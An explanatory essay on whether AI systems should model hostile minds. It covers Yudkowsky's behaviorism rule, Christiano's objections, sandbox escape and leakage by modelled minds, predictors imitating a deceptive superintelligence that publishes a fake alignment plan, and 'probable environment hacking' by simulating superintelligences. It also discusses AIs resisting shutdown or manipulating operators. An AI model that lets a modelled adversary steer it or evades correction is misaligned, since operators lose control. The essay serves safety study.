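# Should AI systems model the minds of adversaries? The information hazards and the case for doing it anyway

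## What it means for an AI to model a mind, and how the worry arose

In artificial intelligence design, behaviorism is the rule that an AI should not model other minds closely enough to predict their particular thoughts. In its plainest form, the rule is that an AI should never model a hostile mind that is searching for thoughts that could break the AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), put it roughly this way in 2022. He worried that an accurate model of an enemy contains the enemy's best ideas, and that the AI running the model would be the first to encounter them. Critics reply that nobody could implement such a ban, that its drawbacks would be too great, or that an AI that needs it has some deeper fault.

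The rule comes from an online novel that Yudkowsky co-wrote. Its hero comes from dath ilan, an invented and very cautious civilisation, and one instalment lists the principles that dath ilan's AI project would follow if it ever had to build something powerful in a hurry. A reader later reposted the list as *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. Although the list appeared in fiction, Yudkowsky intended it as real advice. In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, Yudkowsky (2022) described the items as principles for a "Bounded Thing" that would carry out one task without destroying the world, and he challenged other researchers to write a better list before he published his. He spent an afternoon and about 2,200 words on the list, and said that he had written up some of the items more seriously elsewhere and others not at all.

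Yudkowsky's passage on behaviorism contains a narrow claim about enemies and a wider claim that the AI should model no minds at all. He recommended the wider rule because it covers a conveniently large category that is sure to include the dangerous cases. His one-line summary is milder: "The Thing shall not model other minds in predictively-accurate detail." In another entry on the list, he assumes that the AI has models of its operators, "hopefully behavioristic" ones. So the rule allows some modelling, and how much depends on what counts as detail.

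### Four levels of detail

A model of a mind, in the sense used here, is anything in an AI that predicts an agent's behaviour from its beliefs, aims or reasoning. Such models range from very crude to complete. Take a company's mail filter, and a fraudster who wants the accounts clerk to pay a fake invoice. (The figures below are invented.)

At the crudest level, the filter relies only on statistical regularities. Suppose that 1 message in 100 is fraudulent, that the phrase "new bank details" appears in 20% of fraudulent messages and 0.5% of honest ones, and that a reply address different from the sender's appears in 30% and 3% respectively. The phrase multiplies the odds of fraud by 40, and the different address multiplies them by 10. If the two clues are independent, a message with both goes from odds of 1 to 99 to odds of 400 to 99, or a probability of about 80%. The calculation takes microseconds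 and needs only labelled mail. It doesn't represent anyone's aims or beliefs, so strictly it is not a model of a mind, and it stops working once the fraudster changes his wording.

The filter can do better if its designers assign the fraudster a goal: he wants money, and he prefers whatever method brings in the most. Suppose the filter starts to block links, so that only 5% of messages with a link get through. Messages with a phone number still get through half the time, though victims respond to them half as often. Per message sent, the phone number now earns the fraudster five times as much as the link, so the filter can predict the switch to phone numbers before it has seen one. It cannot predict the text of the message, the day, or the victim. This method still takes little work, since somebody only has to write down a goal and a list of possible moves, and the filter only has to calculate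 which move earns the most.

A detailed model reproduces the agent's reasoning closely enough to predict particular thoughts or choices. For example, the fraudster sends a few harmless test messages and notices that the filter reads text but not pictures. An automatic reply tells him that the finance director is away until Monday, so he decides to put the invoice in a picture and send it on Friday afternoon in the director's name. A filter that went through the same steps could predict that message. This takes far more knowledge of how such people think, and far more computation, because ten plausible options at each of six steps already make a million lines of thought. The fraudster is looking for the filter's blind spot, so a filter that predicts him correctly has to find it too, and an accurate model of him will contain a working attack on the filter. In a mail filter this does little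 harm, because the attack is a piece of text that does nothing until somebody reads it. The next section covers whether it stays harmless inside an AI that acts on its own conclusions.

Simulation is the extreme case, in which the modeller runs the agent's own computation step by step. It predicts everything, including ideas that the fraudster considers and drops. Nobody can simulate a human fraudster, since that would take a scan of his brain and a machine able to run the scan, but it can be quite easy to simulate a fraudster that is itself a program. If the fake invoices come from a language model that anyone can download, and the company can reconstruct the instructions that the criminal gave it, the company can run the same model for about what the criminal paid and read the output.

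An AI can go only so far up this scale. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that an agent which is part of its world has to rely on models that fit inside that world, so it cannot hold a complete copy of its surroundings and itself. By the same reasoning, a small AI cannot simulate a much larger mind step by step, at least not at a useful speed. Most of the dispute is therefore about detailed models, which reproduce part of another mind's reasoning and leave out the rest. Simulation also raises a moral question, which Yudkowsky's passage mentions, because the simulated mind might have experiences. Writers on the subject use the word "mindcrime" for wrongs done to a sentient being that exists only as a computation inside an AI.

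### Being told and thinking it through

People in this debate often call a dangerous thought an information hazard. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose "Information Hazards" (2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or help someone cause it. Two of his many types of hazard matter here. An idea hazard is a risk from a general idea, even without the details. For example, the idea that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb was dangerous long before anyone had a blueprint. An attention hazard is a risk from drawing attention to something people already know. Someone who wants to do harm has thousands of possible methods to choose from and little idea which would work, so a prominent public warning about one of them narrows his search.

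Both types involve somebody passing information on, but in the hazard Yudkowsky had in mind, the AI works out the dangerous content by itself from premises it already has. The usual advice to publish less and classify more therefore doesn't help, because there is no document to withhold. Bostrom's definition is also limited to true information, whereas an AI might change its plans because of a threat from an alien that does not exist, if it takes the possibility seriously enough. The closest of Bostrom's types is probably the attention hazard, in which the facts are also already available and the trouble starts when somebody dwells on them. Still, calling the result of private reasoning an "information hazard" stretches the term.

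### The AI that the rule is for

Yudkowsky proposed behaviorism only for a limited-task AI. *Task-directed AGI*, a page on the now-archived reference site Arbital, for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on alignment, defines this as an AI that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with a bounded amount of effort. Bostrom calls such a system a "genie", in contrast to a "sovereign", which pursues long-term goals in the world on its own authority. A genie can stop and ask its users what they meant, and its builders need to give it only as much power as the job requires. According to the page, building a genie instead of a sovereign might turn an "impossibly difficult" problem into an "insanely difficult" one. Behaviorism makes more sense for a genie because an AI that only has to design a machine or a drug may get by with a poor understanding of people, while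 a sovereign could not.

Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to let its operators correct it, change it or shut it down. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives four minimum conditions: the AI tolerates being shut down, does not manipulate its operators, keeps the means of correcting it in working order, and makes sure that any AI it builds has the same properties. These conditions are hard to meet because nearly any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not then reach the goal. Yudkowsky lists behaviorism as one of more than a dozen properties that would together keep a limited AI corrigible. He expected several of the others, if they worked, to stop a hostile mind's attack from being fatal, but he thought it was better not to model the mind in the first place.

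Many of the enemies in this literature are distant superintelligences rather than fraudsters. A distant superintelligence is a hypothetical, vastly capable mind elsewhere in the universe that an AI can reason about but never observe. An AI could arrive at the idea through legitimate inquiry, for instance by asking why astronomers have found no sign of aliens. No signal passes between them, so everything the AI believes about such a mind comes from its own reasoning about what that mind would want and do.

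Some people think a being that can never send a message might still have influence, because of logical decision theory. This is a family of theories on which an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its reasoning wherever that reasoning is run or predicted. Suppose two copies of one program are in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that one gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent that considers only what its choice causes will defect, because defecting gets it more points whatever the other copy does. But the copies run the same reasoning on the same problem, so they will choose alike, and each will get either 3 points or 1. A program that follows logical decision theory therefore cooperates. The argument also applies to minds that aren't copies, if each can predict the other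 well enough. Two such minds might strike a bargain, or make a threat, across any distance. A distant mind can't bargain in this way with an AI that cannot model it or does not follow this reasoning.

### From Arbital to the present

The idea of limiting an AI's models of minds predates the novel. In the mid-2010s, Arbital listed the "behaviorist genie" as one of three notable kinds of limited-task AI. It would understand material things well enough to invent new technology but have only a very restricted model of human minds. Arbital explains the name by analogy with B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, from a time when respectable scientists avoided discussing what goes on inside a person's head. The reasons in Arbital's summary mostly concern the AI's own users. An AI with rich models of people might create models that are themselves sentient, or might learn to manipulate the people it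 works for. Neighbouring pages on alien superintelligences dealt with enemies. Arbital also described a narrower tool, epistemic exclusion, which keeps an AI from forming beliefs about one chosen subject. In the entry's example, an AI learns about everything else in the world but never learns, or tries to learn, what is in your basement.

Disagreement began almost at once. In the comments on Arbital's page about limited-task AI, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined a genie that consults its users only occasionally and otherwise predicts what they would say. He claimed that it would fail catastrophically only if it predicted wrongly, or if a genie that always asked would also have failed. Replying in *My weak claim is that the...*, Yudkowsky (2015) accepted this only "so long as nothing goes wrong". He argued that a person who reaches the hundredth question without having seen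 the first ninety-nine, because the machine simulated those exchanges, may not answer as someone who had seen them all would. Christiano doubted that an AI could carry out instructions without predicting its users about this well. The one new catastrophic risk he saw was that the AI might come to think it was inside a simulation.

The 2022 list shifted the focus of the argument from users to adversaries. Christiano responded to Yudkowsky's challenge by questioning its usefulness, because he thought a list of desirable properties was not much help to anyone who wanted to know how to produce them. Others submitted their own lists. *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* describes one proposal from Kulveit's list, a penalty for every bit the AI flips while it thinks, which starts small and then rises steeply. This would limit the amount of thinking an AI does, unlike behaviorism, which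 restricts the subjects it thinks about.

The fullest reply came in 2024 from Max Harms, who has worked on alignment at MIRI since 2017, according to 80,000 Hours. Reviewing the literature on corrigibility, Harms accepted the narrow claim and would be alarmed to find an AI running accurate models of hostile aliens, but he rejected the wide claim as an overreaction. His own programme instead calls for an AI that thinks a great deal about the people it answers to. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposed AI models whose overriding objective is to empower designated humans to guide, correct and control them, and it is hard to see how an AI could do that without some idea of what those humans want.

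Three positions came out of this. Yudkowsky's is that an AI should model no minds, or model them only at some crude, approved level, even though this will make it bad at anything that involves people. The second is to exclude only the dangerous minds, such as distant superintelligences and whoever might be running a simulation, and let the AI model its operators and everyone else. Harms is close to this position, and its supporters can point out that no known job for a limited AI requires it to think about aliens. The third is to model adversaries too, and to rely for protection on a barrier between the model and the rest of the AI, a way of making decisions that threats can't influence, or people who check what the AI is about to do. Anyone who runs a mail filter has reason to prefer the third position, because fraudsters will keep modelling the filter even if it doesn't model them.

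## How a model of a hostile mind could affect the AI that runs it

Unlike the mail filter, a more general AI acts on its conclusions, so a model of a hostile mind could do damage in two ways. The modelled mind might escape its confinement and influence the AI's own decisions. Even without an escape, the AI might correctly predict what a hostile mind would write, and people might read the prediction and act on it. An escape depends on more assumptions, though it sounds worse.

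### Escape from inside the AI

Yudkowsky's point about accuracy applies to rules as well as ideas. An accurate model of a mind that resists its operators has to reproduce that resistance, so a limited AI that runs one contains something that breaks the AI's own rules. He then asked what would happen if something broke out of the sandbox (the closed-off part of the system where the model runs), or if information leaked out of it. The argument has three premises: an accurate model of an unsafe mind must itself reason unsafely, the model's outputs feed into the host AI's decisions, and the sandbox may fail or leak.

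An AI that pays a company's invoices without asking anyone can show how much detail each premise needs. Suppose it faces the same fraudster as the mail filter, and knows only that he wants money and has five known tricks. It can work out which trick pays best, but it can't come up with a sixth, so it contains no unsafe reasoning. A detailed model does come up with new tricks, as it did in the mail filter. But a rough description is safe only as long as the list of moves is short. If the AI's designers replace the five tricks with "any message he could send", and the AI searches for the most profitable one, it will find new attacks while knowing only that he wants money.

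A model's outputs nearly always influence the AI that runs it, since an AI that ignored its predictions would have no reason to make them. The possible influence depends on how much information the outputs carry. A choice among five tricks carries a little over two bits, and the worst it can do is make the AI guard against the wrong trick. A predicted message of 200 words carries roughly a thousand bits, which is enough for an argument, a piece of code or a false story about a supplier. Even then, the modelled fraudster can target the AI only if he suspects that something is modelling him. In a crude model he has no beliefs, and in a detailed one he has whatever beliefs the AI gives him, which normally include the belief that he is writing to a clerk. Suspecting that he is being modelled is far-fetched for a fraudster, though less so for a superintelligence that has thought about what other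 AIs might do.

An outright failure of the barrier would let the model act, for example by sending commands to the payment system. Only a running process with some freedom of action could do that, so the model would have to be a full simulation or something close to it. A table entry that reads "wants money" can't send commands. A leak takes much less, because the barrier has to let predictions through for the model to be useful. Suppose the AI predicts that the fraudster will claim a supplier has moved banks, and stores the prediction in those words. If the words "the fraudster will claim" are later lost, the AI believes that the supplier has moved banks and pays, without anyone having breached the barrier. This can happen only if the model is detailed enough to predict particular claims, and designers can reduce the risk by restricting what the model may report. Yudkowsky's list includes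 a similar precaution, in which separate components answer safety questions with only a yes or no.

All this assumes that somebody has built a barrier. Engineers who write a program by hand can put the model of the fraudster in its own process, but nobody builds such a barrier inside a trained neural network. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) analyzes at length how people might safely use AI systems that only predict. It points out that a language model needs machinery for long-term planning to predict people well, because people plan. Further training might then lead the model to use that machinery for its own planning. The paper offers this as a possibility, without experimental evidence. It is probably the most realistic version of the leak, although the modeled mind doesn't try to escape.

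### Christiano's objections and Yudkowsky's reply

The argument is most extreme when the modelled mind is a distant superintelligence. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* starts from the rule that nobody should have a hostile superintelligence anywhere near them. It extends the rule to superintelligences simulated inside an AI, unless people are extremely confident that the AI is aligned and robust. It says the simulated mind might break out "in any number of possible ways" but doesn't describe any. It also acknowledges that the danger is smaller if the AI can't model a dangerous mind.

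In the comments, Christiano called the concern "really unconcerning" and gave three reasons. The first was that an AI could end up with a superintelligence inside it by speculating about aliens only if such speculation were a far better way to create powerful AI than what the developers were already doing. That could be true only if AI development on Earth were going extremely slowly, and he thought going slowly was a dead end for plenty of other reasons.

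His second reason was that an AI with that much computing power to spend on its own thoughts will almost certainly also think about how to think, including whether a given line of thought is safe to pursue. The AI then needs to be well calibrated about its own robustness, that is, to know how much its internal barriers can withstand. Developers have to solve that problem even if the AI never models aliens.

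The third reason was credibility. Christiano thought a concern should meet a higher standard of proof if AI researchers will dismiss it out of hand as crazy. If concerns that sound crazy keep turning out to be unfounded, nobody will listen to a real one that sounds the same, and people who work on safety will lose their reputation.

Yudkowsky replied with a different case. He had in mind an AI with enough computing power to be extremely dangerous, which is safe only because its preferences limit it to a fraction of what it could do. Inside it is a smaller, hostile mind with no such restraint. If designers rely on that restraint and ignore what the AI might be modelling, he wrote, "of course the AI just blows up anyway". He conceded that he wouldn't put this high on a list of things to explain to people who already had trouble taking the subject seriously.

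This answers the first objection. The AI is already powerful without aliens, and the hostile model can be much smaller than its host and still outdo it. Suppose the host uses 1% of its capacity on its task, because it prefers to stop at an adequate answer, while the hostile model gets 5% and uses all of it. The model then puts five times as much effort into getting out as the host puts into its task. But the reply doesn't explain how the model would get its 5%. An AI that stops at the first adequate answer should also stop at the first adequate prediction of an alien, which would presumably be crude. And however hard the hostile model thinks, it can't leave its sandbox unless the sandbox has a flaw.

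Yudkowsky didn't respond to the point about calibration, which seems the best of the three. An AI that knows how weak its barriers are can decline to run a model they can't contain, without a special rule about aliens. He could have said that a limited AI might not reflect on its own workings, so keeping it away from dangerous subjects may be easier than teaching it to judge them.

Calibration also isn't enough in a case Hubinger and colleagues consider, where a system that only predicts searches through possible algorithms to help it with a hard prediction. The system might find a misaligned algorithm and run it. An AI with good aims would avoid this because creating a misaligned AI would conflict with those aims, but a pure predictor has no such aims, however well it understands the danger. They suggest training the system to audit its own searches, which works only if it learns to audit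 before it learns to search. Otherwise, developers could have it reason in many small written steps, so that no single step is big enough to hold a whole search.

The escape argument is therefore a good reason for caution with an AI that is already very powerful and deliberately held back. For a weaker AI, someone would still have to explain how the escape would work.

### When a correct prediction does the harm

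The main argument of Hubinger and colleagues does not depend on the modeled mind escaping. They treat a language model as a predictor that has learned how the world produces the text in its training data. They compare the process that collects the data to a camera, and the model predicts what the camera will show next. A prompt serves as evidence: given the opening of a document, the model infers what sort of world would contain it and continues the document accordingly. They call this conditioning, as statisticians do when they condition on an observation.

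Describing better circumstances in a prompt can get better text from a predictive model. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, wrote that unfortunately there is no single solution. When the same title was labelled as a technical report from ARC, a well-known alignment research group, the model wrote an introduction that promised a full solution. It didn't provide one, but a much better predictor might. Someone could give that predictor the heading of a paper that solves alignment, dated to a future year, and read the text it generates next.

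The trouble is that the predictor also has to guess who wrote the paper. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly the work of two exceptional people, while in 2022 it was almost certainly the work of a machine. As AI improves, more and more kinds of outstanding work will point to an AI author. GPT-3.5 already made guesses of this sort. It wrote an article on the future of AI, and when the researchers had it complete the words "This article was written by", it put "an AI writer". With the same words at the top of the page, before the article, it put "Sophia". (OpenAI had trained the model further after its initial training, which may have biased it towards calling itself an AI.)

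Suppose the predictor is given the request for a full solution to alignment within a year. With invented figures, say it assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance to people solving the problem by then, and a 1 in 1,000 chance to there being a deceptive superintelligence that would publish a fake solution to manipulate its readers. The request implies that one of these has happened, and the deceptive AI is ten times as likely as the human authors. There is therefore about a 91% probability that the predictor's "solution" imitates the writing of a hostile mind. If the request had been for a modest advance that people have an even chance of making within the year, the probability would have been about 0.2%.

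A predictor can imitate a hostile superintelligence without being superintelligent itself or having seen one in its training data. It only has to represent that such an AI could exist and might try to deceive people, an idea common in science fiction. Hubinger and colleagues compare the predictor to a human researcher who tries his best to do exactly what a malign superintelligence would do. His advice would be unsafe to follow even though he has only human abilities.

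They mostly assume the worst case, in which reading the text is always fatal. The actual harm would depend partly on the predictor, because a prediction can be no cleverer than the system that makes it. A mediocre predictor would produce a mediocre manipulator. But even a mediocre manipulator might produce a convincing fake solution, since it is much easier to write an alignment plan that looks sound but has a flaw than to write one that works, and people would be reading the plan because they couldn't solve the problem themselves.

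This argument requires only a predictor good enough to write something persuasive and people who trust the result, whereas the escape argument requires a leaky barrier and a detailed simulation. The argument also implies that predicting the future is fairly safe if hostile AIs are unlikely to exist then, but dangerous if they are likely to. The method therefore works only when things were going to go well anyway, unless somebody finds a way to keep hostile authors out of the predictions.

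### Keeping hostile authors out

Hubinger and colleagues consider eight possible remedies. One would let the predictor imitate a hostile AI but make the output harmless, for instance by accepting only proofs that a computer can check. They don't expect much from it, because people can't formally verify most of what they want from an AI, and the checking may have flaws.

Most of the other remedies try to make the predictor treat a human author as more likely. Users might describe a world in which nobody could have built a dangerous AI, because an earthquake has destroyed the chip factories, or because a nuclear war has set civilisation back but spared enough alignment researchers to continue their work. The scenario only has to be plausible enough for the predictor to treat it as a real possibility.

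This works only up to a point, because users can't tell the predictor that no hostile AI exists. They can only show it news reports and other observations that suggest so, which an existing superintelligence could have faked. Suppose a disaster that stops chip production has a 1 in 100 chance, and the surviving researchers have a 1 in 20 chance of solving alignment in the quiet decades that follow, so the chance of both is 1 in 2,000. If the predictor assigns a 1 in 100,000 chance that a hostile superintelligence already exists, the solution has about a 2% chance of coming from it. If the predictor assigns 1 in 1,000 instead, that figure rises to 67%, and adding more disasters to the story won't lower it. These probabilities are also the predictor's, not the users', who may think nuclear war is quite likely while the predictor, with better evidence, assigns it a low probability.

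Asking about the past would lower this limit, since a hostile superintelligence is less likely to have existed in 2015 than today. But a predictor trained only on old text will perform worse. A predictor trained on recent text has learned that no nuclear war took place in 2015, and may treat a report of such a war as fiction or as the work of an AI that has tampered with the record.

Developers could instead remove all AI-written text from the training data, hoping the predictor learns to predict only text written by people. A few missed documents would be enough to defeat this, and a hostile AI could still get people to write what it wanted. Users could also describe a world where the leading laboratories had all agreed on a safe way to build AI, so that any AI author would probably be friendly. But they would need to know what a safe way looks like, and if they knew, they could build it.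 Hubinger and colleagues think this approach is more useful as a backstop. They also considered asking the predictor what to condition on. This is safer than asking for a full solution to alignment because it asks for less, but the answer still might not come from a human.

Another remedy is to split the research into many small questions that people could plausibly have answered. Users can't feed the answers back in as new prompts, because a year's worth of research that appears overnight looks like the work of an AI. The risk also grows with the number of questions. If each has an independent 1 in 500 chance of drawing a hostile author, users should expect to meet one after about 500 questions.

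The last remedy, and the one the arithmetic most clearly supports, is to ask for less. Users could make a series of increasingly ambitious requests, measure how much the output improves, and stop where the quality levels off, since going further would add risk without improving the output. Hubinger and colleagues hope that careful conditioning could safely match what a group of very able people might achieve under perfect conditions in, say, five years. Above that level, the predictor is bound to attribute the work to an AI, so they don't think the approach scales to arbitrarily powerful systems. They also worry about careless users below that level. For example, a team member who asks what share prices will be when he retires might get what a hostile AI would write for him.

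Asking a predictor to imagine a good outcome could still be worth the risk. According to an analysis by Lucassen and colleagues, it can be better than waiting for a good outcome, as long as the predictor thinks it much less than 50% likely that a hostile superintelligence already exists. But when people act on the predictor's odd advice, the real world looks odder, which raises the probability the predictor assigns to a hostile superintelligence at the next request.

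A prediction can do harm even without a hostile author. Suppose that traders act on a predictor's forecasts, and that the predictor takes this into account. If it forecasts a fall in a share price, the traders will sell, the price will fall, and the forecast will prove correct. A predictor that selects forecasts because they make themselves true is steering the world towards whatever is easiest to predict. That could include people dying, because dead people are easier to predict than living ones. Telling the predictor that nobody will read its forecast doesn't fully solve this, because it may predict that other AIs will guess the forecast and act on it. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the predicted world would have to contain no powerful AIs, friendly or otherwise, which is an even stricter condition than before.

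### How far today's assistants fit the picture

Hubinger and colleagues wrote about pure predictors. Developers of today's chatbots start by training a language model to predict text, but then train it further to behave as a helpful assistant. They often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the answers and the training favours the ones they prefer. Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible but uncertain that the result would still be a predictor, with a built-in assumption about what kind of text it is continuing. The training might instead produce an agent that pursues high ratings or some other goal. In that case none of the remedies would apply, because describing a different world to an agent doesn't change its goal.

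There is a mathematical argument in favour of the predictor. Developers often penalise a model for drifting too far from its original predictions, and Korbak and colleagues have shown that, in the limit, training with this penalty amounts to updating the original predictor on new evidence. Real training stops short of that limit, and the resulting models tend to give a much narrower range of answers than the theory implies. Even if the theory held, nobody could tell which assumption the training had built in, because high ratings fit "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" just as well as "this is a very helpful AI".

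The 2023 paper's central recommendation is to have models predict humans and never AIs. Developers do the opposite when they train their assistants to say that they are AIs. They have a good reason, since a chatbot that claims to be human misleads people. Hubinger and colleagues foresaw the problem. They suggested having the model predict a human who pretends to be an AI, or having a second model rewrite the answers, but admitted that either might backfire.

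More recent work suggests that much of this picture still holds. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a model learns to imitate many characters while learning to predict text, and that further training mostly refines one of them. Their evidence includes experiments in which a narrow change in training shifts the whole character. Because the model learns early on that this character is an AI, it draws on portrayals of AIs in its training text, including science fiction villains. They leave open whether the model also has aims of its own, separate from the character's. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in a short summary of the work, *persona selection model*, that it is confident the idea explains an important part of how assistants behave, but less confident that the explanation is complete.

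Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, returned to the question in late 2025 in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He thought events had largely borne out the claim about pure prediction, and he lowered his estimate of the chance that this first stage of training alone leads to catastrophe from 5–10% to 1–5%. He worried more about the later stages. A weak model can try to act as it imagines a real superintelligence would, but it does so badly, so training discards that character. As models get better at playing the character, training may begin to select it, in either a friendly or a hostile version. He also expected that enough training on long tasks, such as running a business for profit, would turn a model from a predictor playing a part into an agent with its own goals. He judged that models had mostly not reached that point, but said that developers were clearly moving towards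 it.

If he and Marks and colleagues are right, the danger of the correct prediction also applies to present assistants, but in a different form. In the 2023 example, the hostile mind was the imagined author of a document, and people could protect themselves by not asking for the document. An assistant, however, plays a character in every conversation and may have tools that let the character act. If that character is the model's best guess at a hostile AI, the modelled mind directly shapes the decisions of the system that runs it.

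## How thinking about distant superintelligences could change an AI's beliefs about where it is

A hostile mind could also influence an AI that came to believe this mind was simulating it, even if the mind never escaped from a sandbox or got anyone to read its words. In 2007, Rolf Nelson proposed a benevolent use of this idea on a mailing list. He imagined a rogue AI about to turn the Earth into a computer to finish a long calculation. To deter it, people would promise in advance that if they ended up with a friendly AI instead, they would have it build copies of the rogue AI that might have existed, each with the beliefs and observations the original would have had. They would switch off any copy that tried to destroy humanity and let the others finish their calculation. A real rogue AI that had read the promise couldn't be sure it wasn't a copy, so it might leave humanity alone.

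In *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson compared his plan with a thought experiment by the philosopher Adam Elga, in which Dr Evil learns that somebody has made an exact copy of him and will torture the copy unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that a rational Dr Evil would surrender, since he can't tell which of the two he is, but he was "not entirely comfortable" with this. Nelson suspected that Elga himself would not surrender. Nelson also listed six ways his own plan could fail. For example, the AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations, or its makers might have programmed it to assume that its world is real. He thought the chance of success was small, but perhaps worth taking given the stakes.

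Others have since treated an AI's doubt about where it is as a possible safety measure. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, compares this doubt to an off-switch that the AI can't stop anyone from pressing, though he expects the doubt to fade if no simulator ever steps in. *Alignment by default*, an online post, considers a superintelligence that could leave the Earth its sunlight by giving up about one part in two billion of its income. The post argues that such an AI would probably put the chance that it was being tested on whether it would spare its creators well above one in two billion.

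### Turning the idea against an AI's makers

A hostile mind could use the same method against an AI that people rely on. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* calls this "probable environment hacking". The site first named it after Christiano, who objected that other people had noticed the problem before him and that having his name on it would probably hurt him.

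Suppose a laboratory builds an AI to design machines and gives it the goal of doing what its programmers want. The AI receives keystrokes and has to work out who is causing them. It starts to think about superintelligences elsewhere in the universe. One of them might care what happens on Earth and run a million copies of this AI, each with the same keystrokes and memories. If so, the AI is probably one of the copies, because it can't tell itself apart from them. The likeliest cause of its keystrokes is then the superintelligence. The AI's goal hasn't changed, but "my programmers" now refers to the superintelligence, so the AI tries to do what the superintelligence wants.

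As Arbital stresses, the harm comes from the AI's own model of the distant mind. Nobody has sent the AI a message, and the distant mind can't see the AI or find out whether the plan worked. It might still run the copies if it follows logical decision theory, because it would then choose as if its decision also determined what a good model of it predicts. Running them would use some computing power, but the distant mind might gain control of everything that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach. It would be even better for the distant mind if the AI believed in the copies without any being made. An AI that reasons badly might believe in them even if no such mind exists.

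Arbital gives three conditions under which the attack should work by default:

- The AI reasons about what causes its inputs, using "naturalized induction" (in which it treats itself as part of the world it is studying) or something similar.
- It thinks distant superintelligences are likely to follow logical decision theory and to care what happens in our part of the universe.
- Its goal is defined in a way that lets a change in its beliefs about its surroundings redirect it.

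Designers have the most control over the last condition. They could require a check that depends directly on an input, such as a signal from a switch, rather than on the AI's theory of who is behind the input. A distant mind can't stop a person in the laboratory from pressing the switch. The second condition is hard to meet, because the AI has to form a view about what minds it has never observed would want. Arbital's main advice is to keep any limited AI from thinking about distant superintelligences at all.

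### How many copies it takes

Suppose the AI starts out thinking there is a 0.1% chance that a distant mind is running a million copies of it, and a 99.9% chance that there are no copies. In both cases there is one real AI. What probability should the AI assign to being a copy?

The answer depends on how the AI treats its own existence as evidence. Under the self-indication assumption, as Casper defines it, an agent should reason as if it were chosen at random from all possible observers of its kind. The probability of each world is therefore weighted by the number of such observers in it. The world without copies gets a weight of 0.999 × 1, or about 1. In the other world, the copies get a weight of 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000. The odds that the AI is a copy are therefore about 1,000 to 1, a probability of 99.9%.

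Under the self-sampling assumption, an agent should reason as if it were a random observer from only those of its kind that actually exist. The number of copies then doesn't affect how likely each world is to be real. The simulator still has a 0.1% chance of existing, and if it exists, the AI is almost certainly a copy, so the probability that the AI is a copy is about 0.1%.

Philosophers test the two assumptions on a puzzle called Sleeping Beauty. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and flip a coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, make her forget it, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how likely should she think heads is? Self-sampling gives a half. Self-indication gives a third, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads. Philosophers still disagree about the answer.

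The table gives the probability that the AI is a copy for a few other starting points.

| Chance that a simulator runs copies | Number of copies | Self-indication | Self-sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.0001% | 1 billion | 99.9% | 0.0001% |
| 100% | 1 million | 99.9999% | 99.9999% |

Under the self-indication assumption, even an improbable simulator can make an AI confident that it is a copy, provided the simulator would run enough copies. Under the self-sampling assumption, the AI's confidence that it is a copy can't exceed its confidence that the simulator exists, however many copies the simulator would run. The two assumptions agree only once the AI is sure whether the simulator exists.

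Building an AI that uses self-sampling may not be enough, because the result depends on which observers the AI counts as being of its kind, and there is no agreed way to choose them. Suppose it also counts ten billion humans. Without a simulator, about one observer in ten billion is an AI like this one. With a simulator, about one in ten thousand is. When the AI learns that it is such an AI, it therefore has strong evidence for the simulator, and the probability goes back up to 99.9%. An agent that uses self-sampling can also lose money. Casper describes a pair of bets that Beauty will accept if she answers "a half" and considers only what her choices cause, even though together they lose her $2 whichever way the coin lands.

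### Whether experience would correct the belief

Christiano (2015), in *We can imagine two regimes*, distinguished a weak form of the problem from a strong one. In the weak form, the AI makes a few mistakes because of its beliefs about simulations, and people correct them. This limits the total damage as long as a few mistakes can't be disastrous. He called this condition a very hard constraint, because every prediction system could make the same mistake at once and continue until a person stepped in. He also thought that engineers would face a similar constraint for less strange reasons.

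In the strong form, the AI is, say, 99.999% sure it is in a simulation, and could make tens of thousands of mistakes before it changed its mind. Christiano regarded this as a failure of learning, because an AI that has wrongly expected to be in a simulation a hundred times should have learned the general lesson.

He blamed the "uniform prior over observers", the rule that an AI should think itself equally likely to be any of the observers it can't tell apart from itself. He contrasted it with AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that considers every computable way of predicting and gives simpler ones more weight. Some quite simple predictors reject the simulation argument. Suppose the rule "assume that no simulator will step in" takes 20 bits more to write down than the simulation argument. It then starts with about a millionth of the weight, however many copies of the AI there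 are. If the simulation argument gives even odds that a simulator will step in at each decision, every uneventful decision doubles the relative weight of the no-simulator rule, and the two are level after 20 decisions. If it gives odds of only one in a thousand, that takes about 14,000 decisions. A uniform prior puts no such limit on the AI's confidence that it is in a simulation, which always rises with the number of copies.

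Yudkowsky replied that the belief might be true. If an AI can be hacked only when it correctly predicts that distant superintelligences are running millions of copies of it, he would expect them to run the copies, since simulating an AI at that early stage would take very little compute. A safeguard that removes only false beliefs would then fail to remove this one. Christiano thought that calling such beliefs true or false already assumes too much philosophy.

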